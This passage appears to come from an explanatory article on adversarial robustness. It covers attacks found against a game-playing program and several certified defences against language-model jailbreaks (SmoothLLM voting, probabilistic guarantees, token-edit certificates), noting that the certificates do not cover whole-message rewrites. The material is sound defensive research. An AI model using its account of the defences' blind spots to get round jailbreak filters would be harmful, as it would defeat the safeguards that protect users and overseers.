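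Most of the successful attackers used variations on the same ring-shaped groups. A person would find these variations minor and no harder to defend against, so the program had evidently learned to handle particular shapes but not the general rule. The 91% attacker in the first row found an unrelated weakness.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect against the rest. In their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as training the defence. They suggest speeding up the search with latent perturbations, or training the program against a varied population of opponents instead of only itself.

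### Certificates for text

The certificates that exist for text are much narrower than those for images. SmoothLLM, a relative of randomised smoothing, makes N copies of a prompt, randomly changes some characters in each, and takes a majority vote on whether the answers are harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the probability that the defence holds as

$$\sum_{t=\lceil N/2\rceil}^{N}\binom{N}{t}\,\alpha^{t}(1-\alpha)^{N-t},$$

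where α is the probability that the attack fails on one changed copy. With ten copies and α = 0.8, the result is 99.4%.

The difficulty is knowing α. SmoothLLM's guarantee assumes that an adversarial string always stops working once at least k of its characters change. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this rarely holds, because attack success rates decline gradually as more characters change. It instead assumes that changing at least k characters makes the attack fail with at least a certain probability, which it estimates from known attacks. Unlike an image certificate, the resulting guarantee depends on future attacks behaving like the known ones.

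*Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026) makes no such assumption about the attack. It certifies that a classifier's verdict on a prompt, safe or harmful, survives any r token edits. The classifier votes over many random samples, each containing only k of the prompt's n meaningful tokens. A sample contains none of the edited tokens with probability

$$\binom{n-r}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}.$$

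If a prompt has 50 tokens, three of them are edited and each random sample contains 10, then 50.4% of the samples avoid every edit. In the worst case, the classifier's verdict changes on all the other samples, so the original verdict needs at least 99.6% of the vote before the edits to be sure of keeping its majority. Smaller samples avoid the edits more often, but they make the classifier less accurate because it has less of the prompt to work from.

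Even then, the certificate covers only the verdict on the prompt and only changes to a few tokens, so it does not cover an attacker who rewrites the whole message. For agents, Google points to CaMeL, a design that treats the language model as an untrusted component and places security controls in the system around it.
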